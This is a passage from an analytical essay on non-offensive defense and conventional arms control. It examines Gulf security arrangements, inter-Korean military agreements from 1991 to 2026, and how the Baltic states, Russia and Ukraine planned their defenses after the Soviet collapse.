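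That presence had not reliably protected its hosts even before the war. On September 9, 2025, Israel bombed Doha, the capital of Qatar, which hosts Al Udeid. Stimson Center's *A Turning Point for Gulf Security* notes that Qatar was also a Major Non-NATO Ally, a US legal status that gives easier access to arms and cooperation. Bahrain, Kuwait and, since 2026, Saudi Arabia hold the same status, but it is not a mutual defense pact (Fiker Institute, 2026). Three weeks after the bombing, President Trump signed an executive order promising to treat an attack on Qatar as a threat to the United States, but a later president can withdraw the order without asking Congress.

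Saudi Arabia sought a second protector and in September 2025 signed a mutual defense agreement with Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons and a large army. The Stimson Center has since argued for strengthening the pact as a way around the GCC's internal divisions. The pact revives the exchange of Gulf money for foreign soldiers behind the Damascus Declaration, but with a partner that is farther away and has less interest in Arab politics. Pakistan also borders Iran, so it has its own reasons to avoid a war there.

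The GCC has also moved toward joint defense. On November 10, 2026, its defense ministers approved a forward command in Kuwait, with assigned forces, under the six states' Unified Military Command (Arab News, *Gulf states to base joint forces in Kuwait after Iranian attacks*, 2026). Kuwait had suffered the most from Iranian attacks. *Will the GCC’s new military command in Kuwait strengthen Gulf defenses* (Malvisi, 2026) cites analysts who thought the command's success would depend on troop commitments, shared intelligence and authority to respond without long political consultations. Gulf rulers have been reluctant to give that authority to their own generals, let alone to a neighbor's.

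None of this has ended the Gulf states' dependence on Washington. The Quincy Institute describes Qatar and Saudi Arabia as the world's largest importers of American weapons, and finds that Gulf governments are adding new partners while staying closely aligned with the United States. CSIS expects them to seek a formal treaty. Quilliam and Alexander argue in *Iran and Gaza conflicts teach Gulf states a hard-power lesson* (2026) that Gulf states should stop relying on American guarantees, but these states would still need American interceptors, radars and spare parts for many years.

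Some recent proposals come close to Møller's package. Chatham House's *A new security strategy for the Gulf Arab states* (2026), published in December, recommends integrated Gulf defenses, a non-aggression pact with Iran and a more advisory role for the United States. Such a pact could build on at least some existing contact. In October the Saudi defense minister, Pakistan's army chief and the head of Turkish intelligence met Iran's president in Tehran, although *In America First era, Persian Gulf states beef up security* (Freer, 2026) still described the war as ongoing in November. The Gulf governments could promise not to attack Iran or let others attack it from their territory, but they could not make promises for Israel or the United States, whose attack had started the war.

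## The Korean peninsula: two armies with different strengths

Both Koreas had plenty of soldiers, unlike the Gulf monarchies. North Korea had the larger army and kept most of it near the border. South Korea was richer, had better weapons and could count on the United States. Each government could cite the other's advantages as a threat, and they argued for decades over who should disarm first.

### What each side feared

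Wendt (1993), in *U.S. Conventional Arms Control for Korea*, estimated that the North had about 14,000 artillery pieces and could use some 8,000 of them in an attack launched with little warning. He wrote the study for the US Army at RAND, an American research organization. He also estimated that about 80 percent of the equipment in the North's active units lay within 100 kilometers of the Demilitarized Zone (DMZ), the four-kilometer-wide strip that has separated the armies since the 1953 armistice. He expected the North to open gaps in the South's front line with massed artillery and infantry, then send mechanized brigades through them. The brigades would try to overrun the second defense line before the South could call up the reservists who manned it, and to seize the airfields and ports before American reinforcements landed.

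South Korea has much the same problem as Israel. The DMZ is about 30 kilometers from the northern edge of Seoul (Anderson and Press 2025), so the South cannot give up ground to gain time without giving up its capital. The North could also shell the city without capturing it. CSIS's *Conventional Arms Control on the Korean Peninsula* (2002), a report by a working group of American former officials and scholars, judged that North Korea had no realistic prospect of winning a war but could do unacceptable damage to a metropolitan area of 13 million people.

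That damage may be smaller than people have long assumed. In *Lost Seoul*, Anderson and Press modeled an artillery attack and estimated about 2,600 civilian deaths in the case they consider most plausible, a North Korean attack during a major crisis. Their estimate is for the North Korean army of the 2020s, after decades of poverty, and applies less well to the army of 1990.

The North had its own reasons to worry. By the late 1990s it was spending about a quarter of its national income on defense, while famine killed between tens of thousands and two million people. The Soviet Union had collapsed, and China had opened relations with Seoul. *Arms Control and Peace on the Korean Peninsula* (Moon, 1997) argued that the North feared the United States more than it feared the South, which it regarded as an American puppet. Limits on the armies in Korea could do little about that fear, because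 American air and missile strikes could come from aircraft carriers or distant bases (Han, Davis and Darilek, 2000, *Time for Conventional Arms Control On the Korean Peninsula*).

### Møller on Korea, before and after unification

Møller wrote a paper on Korea in 1995 and returned to the subject in *A common security and NOD regime for the Asia-pacific?* (1997), as part of a scheme for the wider region. He treated the region as three separate groups of states, in Northeast Asia, Southeast Asia and the Pacific. He did not find the region as a whole excessively militarized, but made a partial exception for Northeast Asia, which includes the two Koreas.

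His formula for mutual defensive superiority was harder to apply in Korea than it looked. South Korea would be secure if its defense, with American help, was stronger than the North's attack, which could be achieved by moving or scrapping northern tanks and guns. North Korea would be secure only if its defense was stronger than the combined attack of South Korea and the United States. No plausible northern army could meet that condition by itself, so the North's security depended on American restraint.

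Korea's troop density suited the European designs better than that of any other region outside Europe. CSIS counted nearly two million troops on the two sides of the border, on a peninsula of about 220,000 square kilometers. That is roughly nine troops per square kilometer, more than three times the density of NATO's ground forces in Central Europe. The comparison is inexact because the Korean total includes sailors and airmen, but either Korea had enough troops to fill a web of light infantry many times over. The mountains along much of the border also favor a defender.

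Møller also proposed NOD as a guide for Korea's armed forces after unification. A united Korea would inherit two armies built to fight each other, and its neighbors would be China, Russia and Japan. It could not match China militarily, and a large army with long-range aircraft and missiles might alarm Japan. A force that could inflict heavy losses on an invader without threatening its neighbors would suit Korea fairly well.

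Han and colleagues also imagined a much smaller but highly competent military, but they wanted it to join regional missions with the United States. They expected American troops to shift from heavy ground forces near the center of the country to ships and aircraft at its edges. Wendt was more worried about a complete American departure. If the United States left Korea, it might come under pressure to leave Japan as well. Japan might then rearm and frighten the whole region, creating a new security dilemma after unification had ended the one between the two Koreas.

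### Who should go first

The North was the first to offer large cuts. From the 1950s it called for all foreign troops to leave and for each Korea to limit its army to 100,000 soldiers. The South relied on American troops and opposed both demands. In the late 1980s the North added dates and stages to its proposals. *Regional Non-Nuclear Options from South Korea's Perspective* (Cheon) describes the North's plans of 1987, 1988 and 1990, and *Background and Options for Nuclear Arms Control on the Korean Peninsula* (Oh, 1992) compares the two sides' positions in the talks that followed.

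| Proposal | Troop ceiling for each Korea | Timetable | Order of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| North, July 1987 | 100,000 | Four years | Troop cuts alongside withdrawal of US forces and nuclear weapons |
| North, November 1988 | 100,000 | Three years | US forces and nuclear weapons move to the far south by the end of 1989; US ground forces and nuclear weapons leave by the end of 1990 |
| North, May 1990 | 300,000 at first, 100,000 in the end | Three to four years | Confidence building, troop cuts and removal of US nuclear weapons together |
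| South, 1989–1992 | None until the last stage | No dates | Political measures, then military confidence building, then arms cuts |

In its 1988 plan, the North drew a line at 35 degrees 30 minutes north, close to the port of Pusan. American troops would have moved some 250 kilometers south of the border in the first year and left in the second. The South would have lost its ally's troops before the two Koreas had finished cutting their own forces.

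The South wanted to build trust first. It asked for mutual recognition, a hotline between the defense ministries, exchanges of military information and 45 days' notice of any exercise by a brigade or larger unit. These requests were modest, but they required the North to give up some of the secrecy its army relied on for surprise before the two sides discussed American troops. The North wanted to ban exercises with foreign forces and any exercise by a division or larger unit.

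Some of the North's demands contradicted NOD. It wanted the South to destroy a "cement wall" along the southern side of the DMZ. According to Oh, the wall was a series of tank barricades. Such barriers were among the most clearly defensive structures on the peninsula. Møller had warned that walls can free troops for an attack elsewhere, but it is hard to see how removing these barricades would have made war less likely.

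The North's proposed troop limits were more generous than its proposed order of steps. Cutting its army from 1.1 million to 100,000 would have meant dismissing ten of every eleven soldiers. With 100,000 soldiers on each side, the peninsula would have had about 0.9 per square kilometer, close to the peacetime density of the web that SAS designed for West Germany. But the SAS web would have tripled in size when the reserves arrived, and the North had an enormous militia that a limit on regular troops would not have covered. Oh reviewed the views of four South Korean specialists on the offer. Three considered the first ceiling of 300,000 a serious proposal, prompted by the North's economic troubles, and the fourth thought the North still meant to unify the country by force.

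Wendt's American plan shifted the burden to the North by setting equal ceilings on artillery, tanks and armored personnel carriers, with South Korean and American equipment counted together. The North had far more of all three, so it would have made most of the cuts, while the United States and South Korea made smaller ones tied to northern progress. Wendt left out limits on troops because inspectors would struggle to count them. He also left out limits on "offensive" units, because any balanced army needs units that can counterattack, and those units could also invade. He shared NOD's aim of preventing a surprise attack, and his objection to it was practical.

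Wendt said openly that the plan was meant to protect the American presence. If the two Koreas agreed on equal forces between themselves, some Americans might decide that their troops could go home. He conceded that his offer might not be enough for the North and suggested that other inducements might have to come from outside the negotiations.

### Han's simulated surprise attack

Few researchers tested whether any of these measures would make an invasion less likely to succeed. Yong-Sup Han, a South Korean analyst at RAND, did so in *Designing and Evaluating Conventional Arms Control Measures* (Han 1993). He later contributed a chapter on the inter-Korean talks to a book on East Asia that Møller edited. The 1993 study first drew three criteria from past negotiations in Korea and Europe: whether a measure could be legally binding, whether each side could verify it, and whether the other side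 might agree to it. Han then simulated a one-day surprise attack by the North and measured how far its forces advanced into the South with and without each measure. He judged that a measure improved stability if it shortened the advance.

| Package | Effect on stability | Verification |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence- and security-building measures | May reduce it | Easier |
| A zone without deployed forces, unequal on the two sides | Improves it | Harder |
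| A smaller Team Spirit exercise and fewer northern forces near the border | May reduce it if only the exercise is cut | Easier for the exercise |
| Cuts in South Korean, American and northern forces | Improves it if the North cuts alone | Harder |

Han concluded that the empty zone and unilateral northern cuts would help the South most, while hotlines, notifications and a smaller version of Team Spirit, the large annual exercise of American and South Korean troops, might leave it worse off. This is probably because an army that trains less, or trusts the other side's notifications too much, reacts more slowly to a surprise.

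Han and colleagues later specified the size of the zone, with the North withdrawing its forces 40 to 50 kilometers from the DMZ and the South 20 to 30. The South would withdraw less because Seoul is so near the DMZ. A withdrawal of 30 kilometers would place its army at the edge of the capital, while Pyongyang is well over 100 kilometers from the border. Northern tanks would have to cross the empty zone in full view before they reached the DMZ, and many of the guns aimed at Seoul would be out of range. *Confidence Building on the Korean Peninsula* (Vannoni, Duggan and colleagues 1997), a joint project of an American national laboratory and a South Korean defense institute, developed a concept for the two sides to monitor limited-force zones together.

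This was the most rigorous work anyone did on a disengagement scheme for Korea, but the simulation tested only whether the South could stop the North. Common security also requires that the North be able to stop the South and the United States. Unilateral northern cuts were almost certain to score well because the simulation counted only northern advances. It did not measure how much more exposed those cuts would have left the North to its enemies.

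The test was also unfair to confidence building. A hotline or an exchange of observers is supposed to prevent a war that neither side wants, for example after one army mistakes the other's exercise for an attack. Han's simulation began with a deliberate invasion, so it could not test whether these measures prevent such wars. Measuring distance also left out how many people would die under artillery fire in Seoul, which the North could shell without advancing.

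The results also showed that the measures that did most for the South's safety demanded the most from the North and needed the most intrusive inspections, while those that were easy to verify did little for defense or weakened it. Han therefore proposed making each concession strictly conditional on one from the other side.

### The Basic Agreement and the inspectors

The two Koreas made rapid progress for a few months around the end of 1991. Their prime ministers signed the Basic Agreement that December. It settled the dispute over whether confidence building or arms cuts should come first by putting both on the same agenda. A joint military commission was to work on notice of exercises, a hotline, peaceful use of the DMZ and phased arms reductions, including the elimination of weapons of mass destruction and attack capabilities. Eliminating attack capabilities is close to the definition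 of non-offensive defense, but the governments left the commission to work out which capabilities that covered.

Nuclear diplomacy moved even faster, largely through unilateral steps. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced the withdrawal of American tactical nuclear weapons from around the world. South Korea's president, Roh Tae-woo, promised in November not to build nuclear weapons or the plants that produce material for them, and declared in December that no nuclear weapons remained in the country. On December 31 the two Koreas agreed to a joint declaration banning nuclear weapons, reprocessing and uranium enrichment on both sides. A week later the South canceled Team Spirit for 1992, and at the end of January the North signed an agreement to admit international nuclear inspectors.

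This was close to the gradualism that Møller favored for the two Koreas. The Kansas State University thesis *Korean arms control* had recommended using American withdrawals from Korea in this way, on the grounds that the South could not use them as bargaining chips. The exchange worked as long as each step was easy to see and reduced security only slightly, but it failed when the two sides had to inspect each other.

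The two Koreas could not agree on what counted as an equal inspection. The South wanted to trade access to a nuclear site for access to a nuclear site, and a military base for a military base. As a trial, it offered visits to the air base at Kunsan and a civilian nuclear facility in return for visits to the North's air base at Sunchon and its nuclear complex at Yongbyon. The North wanted to inspect all the American bases in the South in exchange for Yongbyon alone. The South had accepted international inspection of its nuclear facilities since 1975 and saw no reason to reveal military secrets to get the North to comply. The North had lived beside American nuclear weapons for decades and had only Roh's word that they had been removed.

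When the North refused further inspections, the allies held Team Spirit again in 1993, and in March the North announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The crisis brought the peninsula close to war before the United States and North Korea reached the Agreed Framework in 1994, which froze the North's plutonium program in return for fuel oil and two reactors. Han and colleagues blamed the loss of the conventional talks partly on northern infiltration of the South and Washington's focus on the nuclear question. The North had also learned that it could deal with the United States directly, so it had less reason to bargain with Seoul.

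Very little of the Basic Agreement went into effect. After the first summit between the two Koreas in June 2000, Han and colleagues urged an ambitious second attempt in which the South would discuss political, economic and military questions together. They feared that the South would otherwise hand over its economic aid and still face the same guns. If the North refused, they thought, its refusal would at least reveal something about its intentions. CSIS replied two years later that proposals to move the northern army were "all but certain to fail" and might also block progress on missiles and nuclear weapons. It wanted to begin with the modest measures that the two sides had already agreed to.

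### The ally at the center of the quarrel

The South's greatest advantage was its alliance with the United States, which was also what it least wanted to negotiate. South Korea, the United States, North Korea and China held six rounds of talks between 1997 and 1999. The North resisted discussing security because the United States and the South would not put American forces on the agenda.

Moon doubted that arms control could go far with American troops in the South, but he also thought South Koreans would not accept even a gradual withdrawal. He proposed replacing the armistice with a peace treaty between the two Koreas while the American troops stayed. The United States would give the North a security assurance and might turn its troops into peacekeepers. If that did not satisfy the North, Washington could also establish military cooperation with both Koreas.

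The proposal had some basis, since Han and colleagues reported that North Korea had shown willingness to accept American troops if they became neutral. But South Korea had built its defense around an ally that promised to fight on its side, and neutral troops would instead have been peacekeepers between the two armies.

The South also cannot promise the North restraint by itself, because an American general would command the combined South Korean and American forces in a war. South Korean governments have tried for years to change this. In October 2026 President Lee Jae-myung again asked for wartime command as early as possible, and he insisted on calling the change a restoration, according to *Lee calls for swift ‘restoration,’ not ‘transfer,’ of wartime command from US* (Ji, 2026). The change would make a southern promise of restraint more meaningful, though the North would still have to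 consider American aircraft elsewhere in the Pacific.

### The 2018 military agreement

The most detailed military agreement between the two Koreas came out of the nuclear crisis of 2017. South Korea's president, Moon Jae-in, used the Winter Olympics to open talks with the North's leader, Kim Jong-un. On September 19, 2018, during a summit in Pyongyang, their defense chiefs signed the agreement, which committed both sides to stop hostile acts on land, at sea and in the air. The two sides had left the larger nuclear question to Kim and President Donald Trump.

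The agreement limited what forces could do near the Military Demarcation Line, which runs down the middle of the DMZ. Han (2019), in *Conventional Arms Control on the Korean Peninsula*, lists the distances on each side.

| Activity | Eastern part | Western part |
|---|---|---|
| Artillery drills and field maneuvers | None within 5 km | None within 5 km |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | None within 40 km | None within 20 km |
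| Helicopters | None within 10 km | None within 10 km |
| Drones | None within 15 km | None within 10 km |
| Balloons | None within 25 km | None within 25 km |

The two navies agreed to stop firing and exercising in buffer zones off both coasts and to cover the barrels of their coastal guns. The two sides disarmed the Joint Security Area at Panmunjom, where their soldiers had stood face to face. Each side also withdrew 11 guard posts from the DMZ by the end of November 2018, as a first step toward removing them all.

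South Korean critics thought the equal distances were unfair. With its American ally, the South had much better reconnaissance aircraft, so it lost more from a no-fly zone of the same width, while the North's long-range guns stayed where they were. The critics also objected to a western sea zone that reached farther south than north, because the North had never accepted the sea border there. The South had about 60 guard posts and the North about 160, so removing 11 from each side also took away a larger share of the South's.

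Supporters could reasonably reply that the agreement kept apart the patrols, gunners and ships most likely to start another clash. Han counted about a dozen military clashes between the two Koreas since 2000. The covers on the coastal guns, for example, are cheap, and the other side can check them with binoculars. Removing a cover gives the other side a few minutes' warning, and using covers doesn't weaken the defense.

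By the standard of NOD, however, the agreement achieved little disengagement. It withdrew a few infantry posts but left the tanks, artillery and mechanized brigades in place. The land buffer reached only three kilometers beyond the edge of the DMZ, compared with the 40 to 50 kilometers that Han had once wanted on the northern side. Inside it, the armies could keep their guns but had to stop practicing with them. Han classed these measures as operational arms control, which restricts what forces do and where, rather than structural arms control, which reduces them. The no-fly zone came nearest to disengagement because it kept combat aircraft away from the border, but a jet can cross 40 kilometers in about three minutes.

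The agreement was more useful against accidents than against invasion. After the 2018 summits, members of the NOD circle drew up a plan that went much further, in which both Koreas would restructure their armies in small reciprocal steps until each had shown enough commitment to allow large cuts. The governments never reached that stage. Trump and Kim failed to reach a nuclear deal in Hanoi in February 2019, and the North test-fired short-range missiles ten times that year.

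### Collapse, and attempts to start again

In November 2023 North Korea launched a reconnaissance satellite. In response, the South suspended the no-fly clause so that its aircraft could again watch the border. The North then declared that it would no longer observe any part of the agreement, and its soldiers began rebuilding their guard posts. In January 2024 northern artillery fired into the sea near the South's western islands. By then Kim had abandoned the goal of peaceful unification and described the South as a hostile state. After the North sent hundreds of balloons carrying trash across the border that spring, the South suspended the whole agreement in June and resumed drills near the line.

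The way the agreement collapsed supports part of the critics' argument, because the first clause the South gave up was the one that restricted its main advantage. But the agreement had held for about five years despite failed nuclear talks, missile tests and a change of government in Seoul. Either side could leave within days because neither had to give up any major weapons to comply.

Lee took office in June 2025 and wanted to revive the agreement step by step. In September 2026 he called it and the accompanying Pyongyang declaration his guide (Kim Mi-kyung, *President Lee: 9·19 is a milestone of peace*, 2026). In the same speech, he acknowledged that dialogue between the Koreas had ceased while the North's nuclear forces advanced (IANS, *South Korean President Lee reaffirms commitment to establishing peace regime*, 2026). He placed his hopes in new talks between Pyongyang and Washington.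 Trump had already scaled back the August exercises with South Korea to encourage such talks, and Lee said he respected that decision (The Korea Times, *Lee says respects Trump's decision to promote dialogue with NK*, 2026).

Three days after Lee's speech, an explosion in the DMZ injured three South Korean service members. Yi's *President keeps NK dialogue push amid DMZ mine dispute* (2026) reports that the South blamed northern mines and that the American-led United Nations Command called the incident a violation of the armistice. The North denied responsibility. At a ceremony on October 1, Lee still promised to look for practical ways to reduce tension, but he also reaffirmed plans for nuclear-powered submarines and wider military use of AI (The Korea Times, *Lee vows to seek measures to reduce military tensions with N. Korea*, 2026). The submarines may help track northern vessels that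 carry missiles, but their range and endurance are hard to reconcile with a purely defensive posture.

### What nuclear weapons changed

Møller had hoped that a strong conventional defense would make nuclear weapons unnecessary. North Korea never had such a defense against its main enemy, and its conventional forces had fallen behind as the South's improved. It tested its first nuclear device in 2006. The Atlantic Council says the North relies heavily on the threat of nuclear escalation because its enemies are far ahead in other weapons and in wealth. Dalton and Kim (2023), in *Rethinking Arms Control with a Nuclear North Korea*, do not expect the North to disarm voluntarily and argue for arms control that reduces the danger of nuclear use.

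These weapons weakened the case for a purely conventional scheme. In 1993, moving the North's artillery back 50 kilometers would have removed much of the threat to Seoul, but a nuclear missile can reach the city from anywhere in North Korea. Mutual defensive superiority also stops working, because no defense can be confident of stopping every missile and a single one could kill far more people than the artillery. Southern critics of the 2018 agreement reasonably asked why their army should accept limits while the North's arsenal grew.

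But the same weapons make restraint by the stronger side more valuable. Anderson and Press warn that the gap in conventional strength could pressure northern leaders to use nuclear weapons early in a war, before they lose the weapons or lose power. South Korea plans to strike northern missiles before launch if it sees an attack coming, and to retaliate against the North's leadership. Both plans give a frightened government in Pyongyang a reason to fire first. This is a very dangerous security dilemma, and a larger southern lead does not resolve it.

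The Quincy Institute's *From Punishment to Denial* comes close to recommending non-offensive defense. It proposes that the alliance concentrate on making limited northern attacks fail, keep the threat of punishment for an invasion or a nuclear attack, and roll back the South's plans for preemptive strikes. The South would give up some chance of destroying missiles on the ground, a serious loss if war is coming anyway. The change might still be worthwhile, because a preemptive strike would have to find nearly every mobile launcher to succeed, and fear of one could lead the North to attack first.

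## The post-Soviet states: new countries beside Russia

Unlike South Korea, the states that left the Soviet Union in 1991 had no powerful ally with troops already on their territory. Several had to plan their defense beside Russia, which had about a hundred times as many people as Estonia and nearly 400 times as much land.

### Mobile at home, stuck abroad

Møller conceded that restructuring armed forces could not change the differences in size between states. Russia has to be able to move troops across a continent to defend its own territory, since a division from the Moscow region may have to fight on the Pacific coast. An army that can do that can also cover the 200 kilometers from the Russian border to Tallinn, Estonia's capital, so Estonia would have reason to worry even if Russia's generals planned only for defense.

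Møller's partial remedy was the spider-and-web design, in which Russia's armored units would depend on a fixed network inside Russia. Political borders would then limit their mobility more than distance would. Møller thought this could solve much of the problem, but he still expected small states to need allies or a collective security system.

The design would reassure Estonia only if Estonians could check it. Inspectors could count the fuel trucks, mobile bridges, field workshops and mobile air defenses in each division, and measure how far the depots lay from the border. Observers at exercises could see whether units ever practiced operating away from those depots. A shortage of trucks would be weak evidence, since an army can requisition civilian ones within days. The absence of trained bridging units and mobile air defenses would be stronger evidence because they take years to build.

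The remedy is less useful in Estonia because the country is small. A Soviet-built T-72 tank can drive more than 400 kilometers on its internal fuel, so it could reach Tallinn before it needed a fuel truck. The Russian army also moves most of its heavy equipment and supplies by rail. The main railways of the Baltic states, Belarus and Ukraine use the Soviet gauge, so part of Russia's home network continues across the border. The remedy suits a large neighbor such as Ukraine better, because an invader there has to keep bringing up fuel and ammunition for weeks.

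### A manual for the region and sketches for Russia and Ukraine

In the 1990s nobody in Møller's circle seems to have produced a force design with troop numbers, equipment and costs for Russia, Ukraine or a Baltic state, as the Project on Defense Alternatives (PDA) did for South Africa. The closest was the primer on "confidence-building defense" that Conetta and Unterseher wrote for the 1994 seminars in Eastern Europe. PDA describes it as 116 pages long, with 94 charts and tables on how to structure and operate national armed forces. It was a general manual, and each country's planners would have had to adapt it.

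Covering Ukraine's 603,000 square kilometers at the density of the SAS web would have required about 650,000 active soldiers, or 1.9 million after mobilization. Ukraine initially had enough soldiers, having inherited roughly 780,000 Soviet troops, along with 6,500 tanks. But the Soviet Union had built those forces to fight NATO, with their bases and stores arranged for a war in the west. Ukraine could not afford to keep them, let alone rebuild them to face east.

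### Defending the Baltic states without an army, or with a small one

The Baltic states had almost no forces to inherit, so they could choose more freely how to defend themselves. Gene Sharp, an American scholar of nonviolent resistance, thought they might do best without an army. In *Self-Reliant Defense Without Bankruptcy or War* (Sharp 1992), he proposed "civilian-based defense", in which a trained population refuses to cooperate with an invader. Officials ignore the invader's orders, workers strike, and everyone tries to undermine the loyalty of the occupying troops, until the invader cannot govern the country.

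Sharp also considered NOD but rejected it. He regarded it as high-technology guerrilla war that would kill large numbers of the defender's own civilians and leave either side free to escalate. He also distrusted allies, because Czechoslovakia's allies had abandoned it in 1938. He warned that an army too weak to stop an invader might still be strong enough to overthrow its own government. His alternative, a plan for strikes and disobedience, would have avoided the security dilemma because neighbors could not mistake it for preparations to invade.

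All three Baltic governments had turned to nonviolent resistance during the struggle for independence. In January 1991 Estonian officials and activists published a plan for people to treat Soviet commands as illegitimate, document what Soviet forces did and, where useful, take down street and traffic signs. Lithuania's parliament declared in February that only its own laws would be valid under an occupation. Latvia's parliament created a Center for Nonviolent Resistance in June but failed to fund it after independence.

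Those experiences were encouraging, but the Soviet government of 1991 was divided and close to collapse. Civilian resistance faced a harder test in the Ukrainian city of Kherson in March 2022, where residents demonstrated against Russian occupation for weeks. Russian troops broke up the crowds and arrested organizers. They left the city that November, after Ukrainian rockets and artillery damaged the bridges that supplied them. RAND's *Civilian-Based Resistance in the Baltic States* sets more modest aims than Sharp did, such as making occupation more difficult, denying the occupier firm control and helping to win allied support.

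The Baltic governments settled on small armies, with civilian resistance in reserve. *Baltic States* (Jundzis), written in the mid-1990s by Latvia's former defense minister, describes the plan they shared in outline. Mobile units, backed by reservists and volunteers, would try to hold out against an invader until help arrived or other countries had time to react. If the invader occupied the country anyway, guerrillas and civilians would continue to resist. Jundzis was encouraged by Chechnya, where the Russian army had needed almost two months to capture the capital, Grozny. However, the fighting there destroyed much of the city and killed thousands of civilians.

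Planners disagreed about how to fight. According to *Small States—Big Worries* (Heinemann-Grüder 2002), some wanted to defend a few strategic areas and others the whole depth of the country, a choice similar to the one between strongholds and a web. They also disagreed about whether the army should hold a foothold for allied troops or wear the invader down with hit-and-run raids. Estonia's parliament called for "total defense" in 1993, and Lithuania's defense concept combined military defense, guerrilla war and civil disobedience with a request for NATO's help.

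Estonia's forces were small for such ambitious plans. It intended to have 25,000 to 30,000 people under arms in wartime, while a fully mobilized SAS web would have needed about 145,000, nearly a tenth of the population. Estonia's volunteer defense league reported 8,500 members, of whom only some 3,000 were active, and at the end of the 1990s the country's air force existed only on paper. Jundzis explained that fifty years of Soviet occupation had convinced many people that resisting a large army was senseless, while some officers feared that involving civilians would get more of them killed.

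### Russia's 1993 doctrine

Russia might have taken the ideas further. Gorbachev had adopted a defensive doctrine, and Andrei Kokoshin, a scholar whose views Knight traces partly to Unterseher's work, became first deputy defense minister in 1992. But the doctrine President Boris Yeltsin approved in November 1993 kept the language of common security and dropped most of the force design that should have gone with it.

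The Russian Federation Security Council's *The Basic Provisions of the Military Doctrine of the Russian Federation* (1993) declared that Russia regarded no state as its enemy. Russia promised to respect existing borders and to seek security "without detriment to the security of other countries". It also planned to bring home its remaining troops abroad by 1996, while allowing for bases and joint forces in other former Soviet republics.

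The plans for the army were far less reassuring. Along with its deterrent forces, the government gave priority to mobile forces that could redeploy quickly and fight in any region where a threat arose. This was nearly the opposite of what Møller had proposed. Troops were to train for both defensive and offensive operations. Estonia and Latvia both had large Russian minorities, and the Russian government reserved the right to use force if anyone attacked Russian citizens. It also listed the suppression of their rights abroad as a source of military danger.

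In his essay in *Russia's New Doctrine* (Holcomb and Boll, 1994), James Holcomb, an American officer at NATO's military headquarters, thought the doctrine had ended the Russian debate over defensive and counteroffensive operations. He also explained that the Soviet army had kept many skeleton units for reservists to fill in wartime, while Russia now wanted fewer divisions at higher readiness. This change would give Russia's neighbors less warning of an attack. Michael Boll, a historian, was more hopeful. He thought it historic that Moscow had published a doctrine based on national interests instead of ideology. Both could be right, since a Latvian might welcome the end of communist ideology and still worry about Russian airborne divisions.

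Russia could not pay for this army at first. The defense minister complained that parliament would provide only 47 percent of the funds he had requested for 1994, and the troops who entered Chechnya that December fought badly. Russia's weakness gave its neighbors some time, but it also made defensive restructuring seem less urgent.

### Why the new states lost interest

NOD did not address the kind of war that most often followed the Soviet collapse. In Moldova, Georgia, Tajikistan and Nagorno-Karabakh, armed groups, often using Soviet weapons, fought over who should govern a region or a country. Making the national army purely defensive could not have settled these disputes. Some of the wars also brought in Russian troops or gave those already there a reason to stay.

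Russian soldiers were already stationed in several neighboring countries, which undermined Møller's use of the border to separate defense from attack. They remained in Latvia and Estonia until August 1994 and in parts of Moldova and Georgia for much longer, while Russia's Black Sea Fleet stayed in Crimea. Holcomb warned that Russia could use peacekeeping as a legitimate pretext for keeping forces in neighboring countries.

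Soviet habits were also an obstacle inside the new armies. Heinemann-Grüder quotes a Latvian scholar who complained that former Soviet officers still thought in numbers of tanks and "vast armies". The Baltic volunteer forces considered themselves guardians of the revolution, and some mutinied between 1993 and 1996. In 1995 the defense guards of the three countries agreed to cooperate, but a joint defense never developed.

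By then the Baltic governments mainly wanted to join NATO. They began to favor small units for missions abroad and staff officers who could work with Western armies, at the expense of territorial defense. Heinemann-Grüder also found an institutional motive. The armed forces were unpopular and poor, and preparing for membership was their best argument for more money. He did not think the Baltic states faced a military threat that required NATO, and he compared their position with that of Sweden and Finland, which seemed safe outside it. Yeltsin offered the three states security guarantees in 1997, but they declined because the offer came from the country they feared.

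### Alliance for the Baltic states, assurances for Ukraine

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania joined NATO in 2004, after ten years of effort by Urbelis's count. Russia's attacks on Ukraine later led them to take territorial defense seriously again. Šlekys, Lawrence and colleagues report that all three have adopted "comprehensive defense", which coordinates soldiers, civilian agencies, companies and the public. The three states have also begun to fortify their borders and have left the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines. The NOD designers would have approved of much of this, except for the allied troops that now support it. Finland had the kind of army that advocates of armed neutrality admired, with a large trained reserve and long experience of defending its own territory, but it also joined NATO in 2023, and Sweden followed in 2024.

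Ukraine instead gave up nuclear weapons in return for security promises. About 1,900 strategic warheads remained there when the Soviet Union broke up, although Moscow kept the means to launch them. Holcomb read a passage in Russia's 1993 doctrine as a veiled warning to Ukraine not to take operational control of them. Møller counted Ukraine's agreement to give them up among the hopeful signs that countries could stop the spread of nuclear arms. In Budapest on December 5, 1994, the United States, Britain and Russia promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force or economic pressure against it. The last warheads left for Russia in 1996.

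The Budapest Memorandum contained "assurances", a word the American negotiators preferred because it implied no duty to fight. Russia promised to respect Ukraine's borders but was also the country most likely to violate them. The signatories would seek help from the UN Security Council if anyone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons, but Russia had a veto there. If a dispute arose over the promises, the signatories only had to consult each other. When Ukraine asked for consultations in March 2014, Russia declined to take part.

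That month Ukraine's acting defense minister said that only about 6,000 of the country's 41,000 ground troops were ready to fight. Russian soldiers, some of them from the leased naval base at Sevastopol, seized Crimea almost without a shot, and Russia then armed and reinforced a revolt in the Donbas, in eastern Ukraine. Ukraine had been officially non-aligned since 2010. It posed no threat of invasion to Russia, but it lacked the strong defense that NOD requires, so 2014 is a poor test of NOD.

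### What the invasion of 2022 tested

By 2022 Ukraine was much stronger, with eight years of experience in the Donbas, a large artillery force and newly organized territorial brigades. It still had no realistic means of invading Russia, but Russia attacked anyway on February 24. This is strong evidence that a defensive posture does not by itself protect a country from a revisionist state, one willing to change borders or governments by force. Møller's scheme works best when fear of the other side's army drives the rivalry. Russia's leaders objected to Ukraine's politics and its ties with the West, which a different mix of weapons could not have changed.

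The lack of an outside guarantor mattered too. Russia has not invaded the Baltic states, which are NATO members, but that may be partly because it cared less about them than about Ukraine. NATO had made matters worse in 2008 by declaring that Ukraine and Georgia would one day become members. Russia could treat this as a threat, but the declaration set no date and offered no protection in the meantime.

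Deterrence also failed because Russia's leaders expected little resistance. They sent columns toward Kyiv as if they would soon be occupying it. This points to a weakness in NOD that its advocates seldom discussed. Outsiders can count tanks by satellite, but they have much more trouble judging how well reservists, local volunteers and scattered missile teams will fight. An army built from such forces may look weaker than it is and therefore deter less than it should.

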